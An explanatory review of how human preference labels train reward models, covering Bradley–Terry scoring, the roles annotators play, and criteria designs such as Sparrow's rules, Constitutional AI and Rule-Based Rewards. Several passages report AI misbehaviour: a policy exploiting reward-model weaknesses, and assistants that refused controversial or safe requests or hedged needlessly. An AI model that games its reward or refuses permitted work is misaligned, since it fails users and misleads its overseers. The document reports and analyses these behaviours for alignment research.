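# Specifying and auditing the intent behind human preference data for reward models

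## How a preference label becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when they can recognise good output but cannot write a formula for it. For example, a language model can produce many fluent answers to a question about medication, and no simple calculation separates the answer a pharmacist would approve from one that merely sounds kind. So developers show a person two answers and ask which is better. Thousands of these choices train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer, and those scores guide the language model's further training.

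An annotator compares two responses to a prompt and marks one as preferred. The mark is the label, and the prompt, responses and label together form a preference pair. The stakeholders are the people whose wishes the finished system should reflect, including its designers, its users and the public. The intent is what they want the labels to reward, including how to weigh competing aims. The record of a preference pair usually includes the choice but not the reason for it, so a reward model can match the labels well and still reward something that no stakeholder asked for.

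### From a choice to a trained model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the average comparison took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious reward formula.

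Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They called the result InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine responses from the model. A ranking of four responses gives six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model, replaced the final layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and trained it on these pairs.

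No annotator took part in the last stage of training. The language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. The quantity it maximised was, in essence,

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty: π is the language model under training, π_ref is the same model before this stage, KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets how much drift costs. The penalty matters because a reward model is only reliable on text resembling what it learned from. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics involved, warn that without it the language model may exploit weaknesses in the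 scores and get no better by any standard that people hold.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same preference pairs can train the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, so the language model itself defines an implicit reward.

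The annotator can also be a model, called an AI annotator, whose choices enter the data as labels. "LLM judge" is the wider term for any language model prompted to compare or score responses, whether for training or evaluation, and with or without written principles. A principle is one criterion stated in words, such as "do not state falsehoods". *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes one prompt with principles and one without. For harmlessness, the judge receives a list of questions to consider, among them "Does it provide sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care?", and replies yes or no. For answers taken from Reddit, the judge has to predict which of two answers readers would upvote, and the only guidance is that people often upvote what is helpful, relevant or entertaining. A label made from this second prompt would mean only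 that the judge expected one answer to be more popular.

Lambert writes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

### The Bradley–Terry model

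To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring response A to response B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Both scores are for the same prompt. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. The gap is 2, e^(−2) is about 0.135, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/1.135, or about 0.88, which is odds of roughly seven to one. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

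Training runs this in reverse, because the choices are known and the scores are not. For a pair in which the annotator preferred A, the reward model incurs the loss

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

and training adjusts the model to make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible. If the model already scores A two points above B, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it has them the wrong way round by two points, 2.13. The force with which each pair pushes the scores apart grows in the same order (0.12, 0.5 and 0.88), so the pairs that contradict the current scores do most of the teaching.

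The reward model's scores have no absolute meaning. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the probabilities and the loss also stay the same. In statistical terms, as Liu and colleagues explain, preference pairs can identify only differences in reward. A high score therefore does not mean that an answer is good. Lambert points out that the chosen response is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

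The model also represents all disagreement through the gap between the two scores. If 12 annotators in 100 prefer B, it places the scores fairly close together. In its basic form, as Liu and colleagues note, it assumes that all annotators share a single preference mechanism, so it cannot distinguish someone who picks B because she deliberately puts comfort above precision from someone who clicked the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed separately for error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the annotator answers at random. For a gap of 2, this lowers the predicted probability of preferring A from about 0.88 to 0.84. But it corrects only for carelessness, and it treats every annotator and every pair alike.

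### One label, three reasons

The loss takes in a prompt, two responses, and the fact that one of them won. It contains no term for why.

An invented pair makes the omission concrete. A user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a sore back. Response A is two sentences long. It warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and advises the user to avoid it and ask a pharmacist about alternatives. Response B runs to four friendly paragraphs, explains that back pain is common and usually passes, and assures the user that a few tablets will do no harm. The annotator marks A as preferred. Any of these reasons would produce that label:

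- A is right about the danger and B is wrong.
- A is short, and the annotator dislikes wading through long answers.
- A is plain in tone, and the annotator finds B's soothing manner patronising.

Three reward models could each score A two points above B, one for its accuracy, one for its brevity and one for its plain tone. All three would predict the label with probability 0.88 and incur a loss of 0.13. Their rankings would differ on a question where the long, comforting answer is the accurate one, but this pair doesn't distinguish the models.

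A real dataset, with its many thousands of pairs, will often separate the reasons, but only if it includes enough pairs in which a short wrong answer lost to a long right one. Somebody has to arrange for such pairs or at least check that there are enough of them. More pairs like the warfarin example would not distinguish between the three reward models.

### Where intent can get lost

What stakeholders want reaches a reward model through four handovers: from stakeholders to written criteria, from the criteria to the annotator, from the annotator to the data record, and from the record to the reward model. Outsiders can seldom inspect any of them. *Lecture 8*, Lambert's course lecture on preference data, describes an "unaudited gap" from specification through data to behaviour, because companies keep their RLHF work closed and nobody outside can check a trained model against the instructions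 its annotators received.

The people who commission labels have to turn their wishes into written criteria, and they may write down something other than what they want, sometimes knowingly. When Ouyang and colleagues collected training labels for InstructGPT, they had annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed the order, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. They had not used that order in training because it raised design questions they were not ready to settle, such as when a model should refuse. The evaluation instructions still let a much more helpful answer beat a slightly more truthful one, except in "high stakes" domains such as medical advice. Annotators would probably choose response A in the warfarin pair under either set of instructions, but their choice in a closer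 medical pair might depend on which set they used.

The label "more helpful" can be evidence of different things in different datasets. The helpfulness criteria in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) exclude safety concerns and moral responsibility, and give a bare refusal a score of zero. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and otherwise largely left them to use their own intuitions about what the word meant.

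**Criteria to annotator.** An annotator has to understand the criteria, apply them to the case and be competent to judge it. Someone who does not know how ibuprofen interacts with warfarin cannot reward accuracy on the example pair, even if the guidelines clearly require it. Ouyang and colleagues generally told annotators to skip items that called for expertise they lacked, which helps only if annotators notice that they lack it. Their annotators also had to guess what the user who wrote each prompt wanted. With screening, detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions, they agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values as an open question.

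**Annotator to data record.** The data record keeps little of what the annotator was thinking. Christiano and colleagues stored each judgement as two clips and a marker for which one the person preferred, split evenly in the case of a tie. If a contractor could not compare two clips, the pair was left out of the database. With language models, that rule would tend to discard cases where two principles conflict, which are the cases where it would be most useful to know how people weigh them. Strength of preference is often lost as well. Anthropic's early interface recorded it on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, reward model training reduced this to a binary signal. An annotator who thought response B dangerous and one who found it slightly wordy would therefore produce the same label. Because of cost, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor,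 so for those pairs the data cannot show whether a second person would have chosen differently.

The reward model is then trained on the recorded labels and fits whatever in the text predicts them. Ouyang and colleagues tested theirs by holding back one group of annotators at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators they had trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of the held-back group 69.6 per cent. Both figures are close to the rate at which annotators agreed with each other, about 73 per cent, which suggests that the models had learned more than the quirks of particular people. But the figures measure only agreement on choices, so a model that had learned a shared liking for brevity could score as well as one that had learned a shared concern for truth.

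In the same project, a criterion probably changed between the instructions and the reward model. The researchers had instructed annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty. The finished model sometimes hedged unnecessarily. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that annotators tended to favour answers that hedge and that the reward model picked this up. This is plausible, but the rankings alone could not confirm it because they do not show which answers annotators preferred for their humility.

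## Whose judgement a label is meant to carry

Suppose the annotator in the warfarin example had chosen response B, the long and comforting one. Whether her label is a mistake depends on why the developer collected it. The label is wrong if it was meant to record which response is accurate about drug interactions, but it may be right if it was meant to record which one patients would rather read, in which case a pharmacist who corrected it would make the data worse. An auditor who has the label but no statement of its purpose cannot tell whether it is a mistake.

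In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely state the purpose of annotation. He describes three roles annotators could have, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and shows that each calls for a different way of running a labelling project.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to label thousands of pairs themselves. An annotator should pick the response she thinks the designers would pick. If the designers review her label and disagree with it, they have no reason to keep it.

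The evidence model assumes that annotators can tell the designers something the designers don't already know, so a surprising label gives them a reason to change their minds. The label might be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what a community thinks, such as whether its members find a joke offensive.

A label that carries authority is something like a vote. The annotators' choice gives designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, whether or not the choice is correct. Coyne doubts that a lone contractor could have this standing. He requires a random or representative group, which he calls a "mini-legislature", and designers who have consented to its decisions. One objection is that annotators usually answer questions such as "which response is more harmful?", which ask for a belief. Coyne replies that many cases are too open for any fact to settle,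 and that "which do you prefer?" need not be a question of fact. If he is right, the same click can be a vote or testimony, and we can tell which only from the arrangements under which it was collected.

These are the arrangements that Coyne thinks each role requires:

| Role of annotators | Whom to select | What to ask | How to validate | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reproduce the designers' choices | What fits company policy | Gold labels from designers; agreement between annotators | Usually a single verdict |
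| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | What is true, given what they know | Agreement between annotators | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | What most people would think | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | What the system should do | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

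Coyne treats gold labels as a sign of extension, but they are one only when designers write them. Gold labels from pharmacists would be a reasonable check on evidence about drugs.

The case for a single verdict on factual questions rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, under which extra annotators help only if each does better than chance. If five annotators judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, as people with no medical training might be about warfarin, the majority is right about 32 per cent of the time.

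Reducing many people's judgements to a single verdict does more harm when the aim is to learn what a community thinks. If 60 people in 100 prefer response A, a majority vote records only that A won. Training a Bradley–Terry reward model on that verdict alone would keep pushing the two responses' scores apart, while training it on the original proportions would keep the gap at about 0.4.

### When agreement is a good sign

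Developers often check labels by measuring how often annotators agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* why the same level of agreement can be good or bad. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines state one view and annotators apply it, as when a social media company enforces its content policy. Disagreement then means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask annotators for their own views to record how they differ, so disagreement may be what the researchers want to study.

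To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

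Average agreement was 74 per cent in the descriptive group, 94 per cent in the group with detailed guidelines and 73 per cent in the control group. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. The descriptive group's κ was low despite 74 per cent agreement because one label was much more common than the other, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 67 per cent.

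A κ of 0.20 would be a failure for a company that wanted its policy applied, but it could be a valid finding in a survey of opinion. It would not prove that the survey was good, because κ falls both when people hold different beliefs and when they click carelessly. Members of the control group had a criterion and a definition, yet they disagreed about as much as people giving their personal views, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. This was a small experiment on classifying posts, not comparing responses, but it suggests that a brief definition does little to make annotators apply someone else's view.

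Coyne's distinction only partly lines up with this older one. Extension calls for prescriptive annotation, and a survey of community views calls for descriptive annotation. A panel of pharmacists fits neither very well, because the developer hopes the pharmacists will agree but needs them precisely because it cannot write the answers into the guidelines itself. Calling guidelines prescriptive also doesn't specify whose view they contain, since a company or a citizens' assembly could have written them. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) address part of this gap in *The Empty Signifier Problem*. They apply both paradigms to data for language models, and also ask who decides which qualities to measure and who defines them.

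Even under extension, agreement between annotators is not enough, because they can agree with one another and still disappoint the designers. In an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the trained model wrote summaries that annotators rated highly but researchers thought were fairly poor. To avoid repeating this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues defined the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They gave annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback, and monitored how often annotators agreed with researchers. Annotators agreed with researchers 77 ± 2 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4 per cent of the time. The annotators therefore matched the researchers' judgement about as often as the researchers matched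 one another's, but the researchers disagreed too often for their judgement to be a single standard that anyone could fully reproduce.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their annotators

Ouyang and colleagues took a similar approach for InstructGPT, hiring about 40 contractors after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using 75 per cent agreement as a rough cutoff for each task. They also graded candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts, looking for a score of about 6 out of 7. For legal reasons they could not hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech for.

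Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They also named the influence of the contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and of OpenAI's customers, from whom the prompts largely came. For most of the project, those customers joined from a waitlist that had begun with OpenAI employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. Kirk and colleagues single out this account as a good example of explaining who shaped a model.

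OpenAI screened contractors to find people who agreed with its researchers. A separate group, hired without any screening, agreed with one another on 77.3 per cent of comparisons, against 72.6 per cent for the screened group. This does not show that the screening failed, because agreement within a group does not measure agreement with the researchers.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes almost the opposite approach. The Anthropic researchers wrote that their goal was to test training techniques, "not to define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They collected a separate dataset for each. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with a task and chose the better response at each turn. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

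The researchers first recruited from MTurk, an online crowdwork platform. When they selected which workers to keep, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 per cent of the data, and the researchers kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they checked the writing and not the labels. They later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples and found about 63 per cent agreement, which they called poor.

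Coyne places this project under evidence, because the researchers selected for something like good judgement and appealed to the "wisdom of the crowd". That seems the best fit of his three models, but the labels are weak evidence of both good judgement and the crowd's wisdom. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A few dozen prolific workers are also not a sample of any public. Kirk and colleagues point out that the dataset is descriptive but does not account for who the annotators were. This may have mattered little for testing training techniques, but it matters to anyone who later treats the data as a record of what people find helpful. The 63 per cent figure would be a serious problem under extension but would hardly matter in a survey of opinion.

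### Labelling projects that work against themselves

Coyne identifies three ways a labelling project can go wrong by mixing these roles. In one, which he calls self-defeat, parts of the project undermine each other, as when a developer wants to learn community standards but removes annotators who disagree with its staff.

Coyne's published examples of self-defeat are less convincing than the idea. He objects that OpenAI's screening for sensitivity to different groups belongs to the evidence model, while the rest of the project is built on extension. But the flagging test compared candidates' labels with the researchers' own, which is extension. Coyne also allows that if designers want annotators to track something else, such as a community's views, then annotators extend the designers' judgement by tracking it. Even the question about cultural groups arguably falls under this exception, because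 Ouyang and colleagues said they wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

He also criticises Anthropic for keeping a Slack channel to discuss hard cases, which would have mixed the researchers' opinions into the crowdworkers'. The paper's description of how crowdworkers were recruited instead gives the channel's purpose as ensuring fair pay and letting workers report problems.

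When instructions are unclear, some annotators guess what the company wants and others apply their own standards, so the dataset becomes a mixture that nobody can interpret. Coyne calls this fragmentation. His example is an InstructGPT instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The instructions for the final evaluations, where this line appears, define each word with examples and explain how to trade them off, so the line is less vague than it looks in isolation. But at the end of those instructions, OpenAI asks annotators to decide borderline cases by considering which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and then tells them to use their best judgement. An annotator who has been applying OpenAI's definitions must now consult her own taste, and nobody can tell from the label when she switched. The control group in the hate speech experiment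 is better evidence that fragmentation happens. Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain low agreement in RLHF data generally, but nobody has yet shown this.

Coyne worries most about misattribution, which occurs when the public account of a project does not match its design. For example, a company might say that representative members of the public decided how its model should behave, when it had quietly filtered those people for agreement with its staff. The annotators would then appear responsible for any harm, while the company kept control. OpenAI's statement that it was aligning to its own researchers may sound less democratic, but it makes clear who is responsible.

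### Designer control and public authority

Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". In an invented case that shows why, a developer recruits a representative panel of 100 people to judge a joke, and 60 find it offensive. The developer does not, so it drops 30 of the 60 for failing to match its gold labels. The remaining panel votes 40 to 30 that the joke is fine. The developer can truthfully say that it recruited a representative panel and followed the majority, but it has reversed the public's verdict.

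However, designers always choose the question, the pool of annotators and the voting rule. Coyne accepts this, and compares it to a government that sets up an independent agency and then leaves it alone. So designers can decide what to put to the public, provided they do not revise the answers. He adds that annotators' discretion can be limited, in that their view of "harmful" must still be reasonable.

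Worked examples are harder to classify. Coyne counts training annotators on them as a way of suppressing independence, but an example can explain a question without answering it, much as a judge explains the law to a jury without telling it what verdict to reach. An example about a contested case is likely to also answer the question, and an auditor would have to read it to know whether it does.

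The two models can also be used in sequence. A representative body could write the principles, and annotators or a language model could then apply them. As Coyne notes of AI systems that follow principles written by the public, applying the principles extends that body's judgement, not the designers'. His claim is therefore right about any single judgement, which cannot both follow the designers and bind them, but it does not rule out a project that uses both models.

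Whoever chooses the panel has some control over its judgement. Coyne's first example of authority in existing research is jury learning, a method in which the person using a classifier decides which groups of annotators should determine its output, and in what proportions. But Coyne also requires a group to be random or representative to have authority, so a jury picked by the user might have none.

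### Dividing the label into dimensions

Since no single role suits every question, Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and run each one differently. In the warfarin example, pharmacists would judge accuracy, and their labels would serve as evidence about the facts. The company would decide how warm the tone should be, because it has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds and there is no correct answer. The developer would survey the community about an offensive joke and leave political controversies to a representative panel.

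Splitting has practical support. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that even conscientious annotators struggled to choose the best of several summaries when each had a different fault. Collecting more labels and averaging them would not resolve all the difficulties, so the researchers preferred to design less ambiguous tasks where possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists a related way to improve labels, which is to collect a separate preference for each of several written rules.

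But some qualities cannot be fully separated. Response B is harmful because it is inaccurate, so a panel judging harm would also need the pharmacists' knowledge. Splitting also works only for qualities that someone thought of in advance. Kirk and colleagues note that a broad question such as "which is better?" can reveal important behaviour that designers had not anticipated, although it does not record the reason for the choice.

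How a developer frames a question can also decide who gets to answer it. One of Coyne's examples is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. He assigns this question to public authority, even though the election had a winner, because he sees refusal as a matter of democratic legitimacy. If the developer had asked only whether the model's answer was true, the same pair of responses would have gone to people with relevant knowledge.

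The largest problem is how to recombine the dimensions. Suppose a developer trains one reward model on the pharmacists' labels and another on a public panel's views about tone. If 95 per cent of pharmacists prefer A, the Bradley–Terry model puts the scores about 2.9 apart. If the panel splits 60 to 40 in favour of B, the gap is about 0.4 the other way. Adding the scores would give accuracy about seven times the influence of tone on this pair. That might be the right outcome here, but the ratio reflects how much each group agreed, not how much each question mattered, so a unanimous preference about spelling would carry at least as much weight as the pharmacists' labels.

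*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that real labels can conflict in this way. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both worked better, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of each kind of data. The main mixture contained about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Those proportions acted as a weighting between helpfulness and harmlessness, but no annotator had judged what that weighting should be.

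Coyne acknowledges the problem but replies that any single reward already contains an implicit weighting, so his proposal is no worse off. He adds that developers can ask whether designers, experts or the public should set the weights, just as they do for the labels. That is a fair answer to the objection, but somebody still has to decide who sets the weights. Lambert and colleagues make the organisation that builds the application responsible for this, and say it must explain whose preferences it included and how it weighed them.

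## Writing the criteria: instructions, rules and constitutions

Once a developer has decided whose judgement the labels should reflect, somebody has to write criteria that express it. These can be as short as "choose the more helpful response" or as long as a policy with separate sections on hate speech and self-harm. Longer criteria settle more cases in advance, but the people writing them don't see the responses being compared, and they leave less discretion to the annotators, who do.

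### A few general words

A general instruction names the quality to judge and leaves annotators to work out what it covers. It can be used with any prompt, and it lets annotators penalise faults that nobody foresaw. But designers may find out only after training that annotators understood the quality differently than intended.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. They think the likely cause was instructions that asked only about harm. A reply such as "I can't answer that" does no harm, so annotators comparing two responses for harm had good reason to favour it, and their labels were correct under those instructions. The researchers wanted an assistant that declines a harmful request and explains why, but the instructions didn't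 ask annotators to consider the explanation.

For their next round of model comparisons, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The gap in harmlessness ratings between a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness became much smaller than in their earlier work. They credit the new instruction, but they had also switched to a different supplier of crowdworkers, which may explain some of the change.

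General words also have to cover very different requests. "Helpful" could mean obeying a constraint on one prompt and guessing what the user meant on another. Contractors who tagged the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model for Ouyang and colleagues marked about 8 per cent as ambiguous and 7 per cent as sensitive, and found explicit constraints in about 26 per cent.

### Separate rules, judged one at a time

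DeepMind wrote tighter criteria for Sparrow, a chat assistant that answers questions with the help of Google Search. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*) broke "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Some rules included exceptions. The rule against financial advice, for example, allowed general questions about investment. The researchers kept each rule short and self-contained because annotators had to switch between rules.

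An annotator saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and then judged whether Sparrow had. The researchers used these judgements to train a rule reward model, which takes a dialogue and the text of a rule and estimates the probability of a violation. They trained a separate reward model on ordinary preferences between responses. Unlike a preference label, a violation label records which criterion the annotator was applying.

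To find out whether specific rules helped, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 dialogues. In about half, annotators tried to get the model to break one specific rule. In the rest, they tried to get it to break a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other annotators then judged the dialogues against all the harm rules, with two people independently judging each dialogue under each rule.

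Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general one. Specific rules also made better training data. A classifier given the text of each rule had an AUC of 0.85, which is the probability of ranking a random violating dialogue above a random non-violating one. A general safety classifier trained on the same dialogues scored 0.77. Trained on half the data, they scored 0.81 and 0.69.

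The general rule did have one advantage over the specific rules, because it revealed harms that none of them covered. These harms appeared in at least 19 of the dialogues aimed at the general rule, or between 3 and 4 per cent, and all involved misinformation or hazardous information.

Rules about single responses also cannot specify a pattern across many responses. Sparrow could obey its rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when users asked about notable scientists. Reinforcement learning raised its average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10 on a test with questions too ambiguous to answer, where 0 means no lean towards stereotypes and 1 means always giving the stereotyped answer.

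Sometimes a rule does not distinguish between the two responses in a pair. Sparrow's rules include one against giving medical advice, and both answers to the warfarin question arguably break it, although one is safe and the other dangerous, so only the preference judgement would distinguish them. But many of the annotators who supplied Sparrow's preferences had never worked on the rule tasks, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that they sometimes chose responses without knowing that those responses broke a rule.

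The rules also do not say how much each one matters. When Sparrow chose among several candidate responses, it used the score

σ(r − r̄) · (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where r is the preference score, r̄ its average over a set of examples, and pᵢ the estimated probability that the response keeps rule i. During reinforcement learning, the researchers instead took the ordinary average of the rule scores and added it to the preference score, after putting both on a common scale. Suppose a response certainly keeps 22 rules and has a 1 per cent chance of keeping the 23rd. The ordinary average is 0.96, but the product formula gives 0.82, a much heavier penalty for the same violation. Under both formulas a threat costs as much as a piece of financial advice.

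### A constitution applied by an AI annotator

Bai and colleagues replaced human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model. They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each pair of responses. The model read the conversation, the principle and both responses, then chose one of the responses. One principle asks for the response more likely to come from "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person". The probabilities that the model gave to the two options became the label, so a label could record a 70 per cent preference for one response. They made about 183,000 comparisons this way and combined them with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

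The main attraction of written criteria is that people can read them. Bai and colleagues point out that even publishing tens of thousands of human labels reveals little about a developer's aims, because nobody can summarise so many judgements. Written principles are also quick to revise. When Bai and colleagues trained their model too long, it became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to hostile prompts. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve, though the researchers did not measure the change.

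However, most of the meaning still comes from the AI annotator. The principle quoted above doesn't specify what a wise person would think about a particular request, so that is left to the model. The number of principles is a poor guide to how much they specify. Bai and colleagues also used the principles to make a model revise its own answers, and found that using more principles did not raise harmlessness scores. Many of the 16 were very similar.

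Drawing principles at random also gives them weights that nobody chose. If ten of the 16 principles were about harm in general and one was about privacy, general harm would be the criterion for ten times as many labels as privacy.

The strength of the labels also came from a technical choice. When the AI annotator reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities for every choice were close to 0 or 100 per cent, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by limiting the recorded probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 60 per cent corresponds to a gap of only 0.4 between the scores. A response that encouraged violence and one that was slightly rude could both end up 0.4 below a polite alternative, even though the constitution contains no instruction to penalise them equally.

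### Choosing rules for each pair

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, object to selecting rules at random, which they compare to a judge who might apply traffic law to a cybercrime. They also think applying every rule to every pair is inefficient because, by their count, Anthropic alone has published 133 principles.

The method starts with 100 safety rules, selected for variety from 400 that GPT-4 wrote. An LLM judge scores both responses from 0 to 1 on each rule. The method then picks five rules, mainly those on which the scores differ most, but it also considers how relevant each rule is to the prompt. The response with the higher average score on those five rules is labeled as preferred. A second model learns to predict which five rules to use, so new pairs don't need to be scored on all 100. On 25 January 2025, a reward model trained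 on these labels had the highest safety score on the public leaderboard of RewardBench, a test of reward models.

Li and colleagues offer a proof that the rules with the largest differences carry the most information about the true preference. This can be true only if a larger difference on a rule is also better evidence of what people want, which is not generally the case. Suppose one of the five rules concerns dangerous medical claims and favours response A in the warfarin pair by 0.9, while the other four concern aspects of kindness and each favour B by 0.3, so the average favours B. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing rules that overlap as little as possible, but they still weight all five rules equally.

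### A rubric for one prompt

A rubric written for a single prompt can be more exact. A pharmacist might write this one for the warfarin question:

- Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding: 5 points
- Advises against taking them together: 3 points
- Suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives: 1 point
- Is under 150 words: 1 point

Response A earns 10 points and response B earns none. A long answer otherwise as good as A would earn 9, so a reward model trained on these scores would be much less likely to confuse accuracy with brevity. The rubric also records how much its author thinks each quality matters, which a plain list of rules omits.

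A rubric records only what its author thought of, though. A response that met all four criteria and also told the user to double the warfarin would still earn 10 points. Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a great deal of expert time, so there is a strong incentive to let a language model do it. The criteria would then reflect only the model's judgment unless an expert checked them.

### What OpenAI's safety instructions left out

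In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which OpenAI's annotators ranked responses to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some annotators favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The researchers cite this as an example of annotators relying on personal biases when instructions are incomplete.

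The other mistake was an omission in the instructions, which could skew the data even if every label was correct. Annotators had to collect four varied responses to each prompt and rate them from 1 to 7. The instructions did not say how many of the safe prompts should have a needless refusal among the four, and only about a third did. Across the data, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The model trained on these ratings refused every safe request in the researchers' evaluation, even though the safety data made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training set. To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. They then used the revised data to train the human-feedback model that they compared with their own method.

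### How Rule-Based Rewards work

Mu and colleagues' method, Rule-Based Rewards, starts with two written policies. The content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy assigns each category a response type. The model should answer a request for malware with a "hard refusal", a brief apology and a statement that it cannot help. A user who expresses a wish to die should get a "soft refusal" that acknowledges their emotional state. The model should comply with a request to classify a hateful passage, because the user is not asking for new hateful text.

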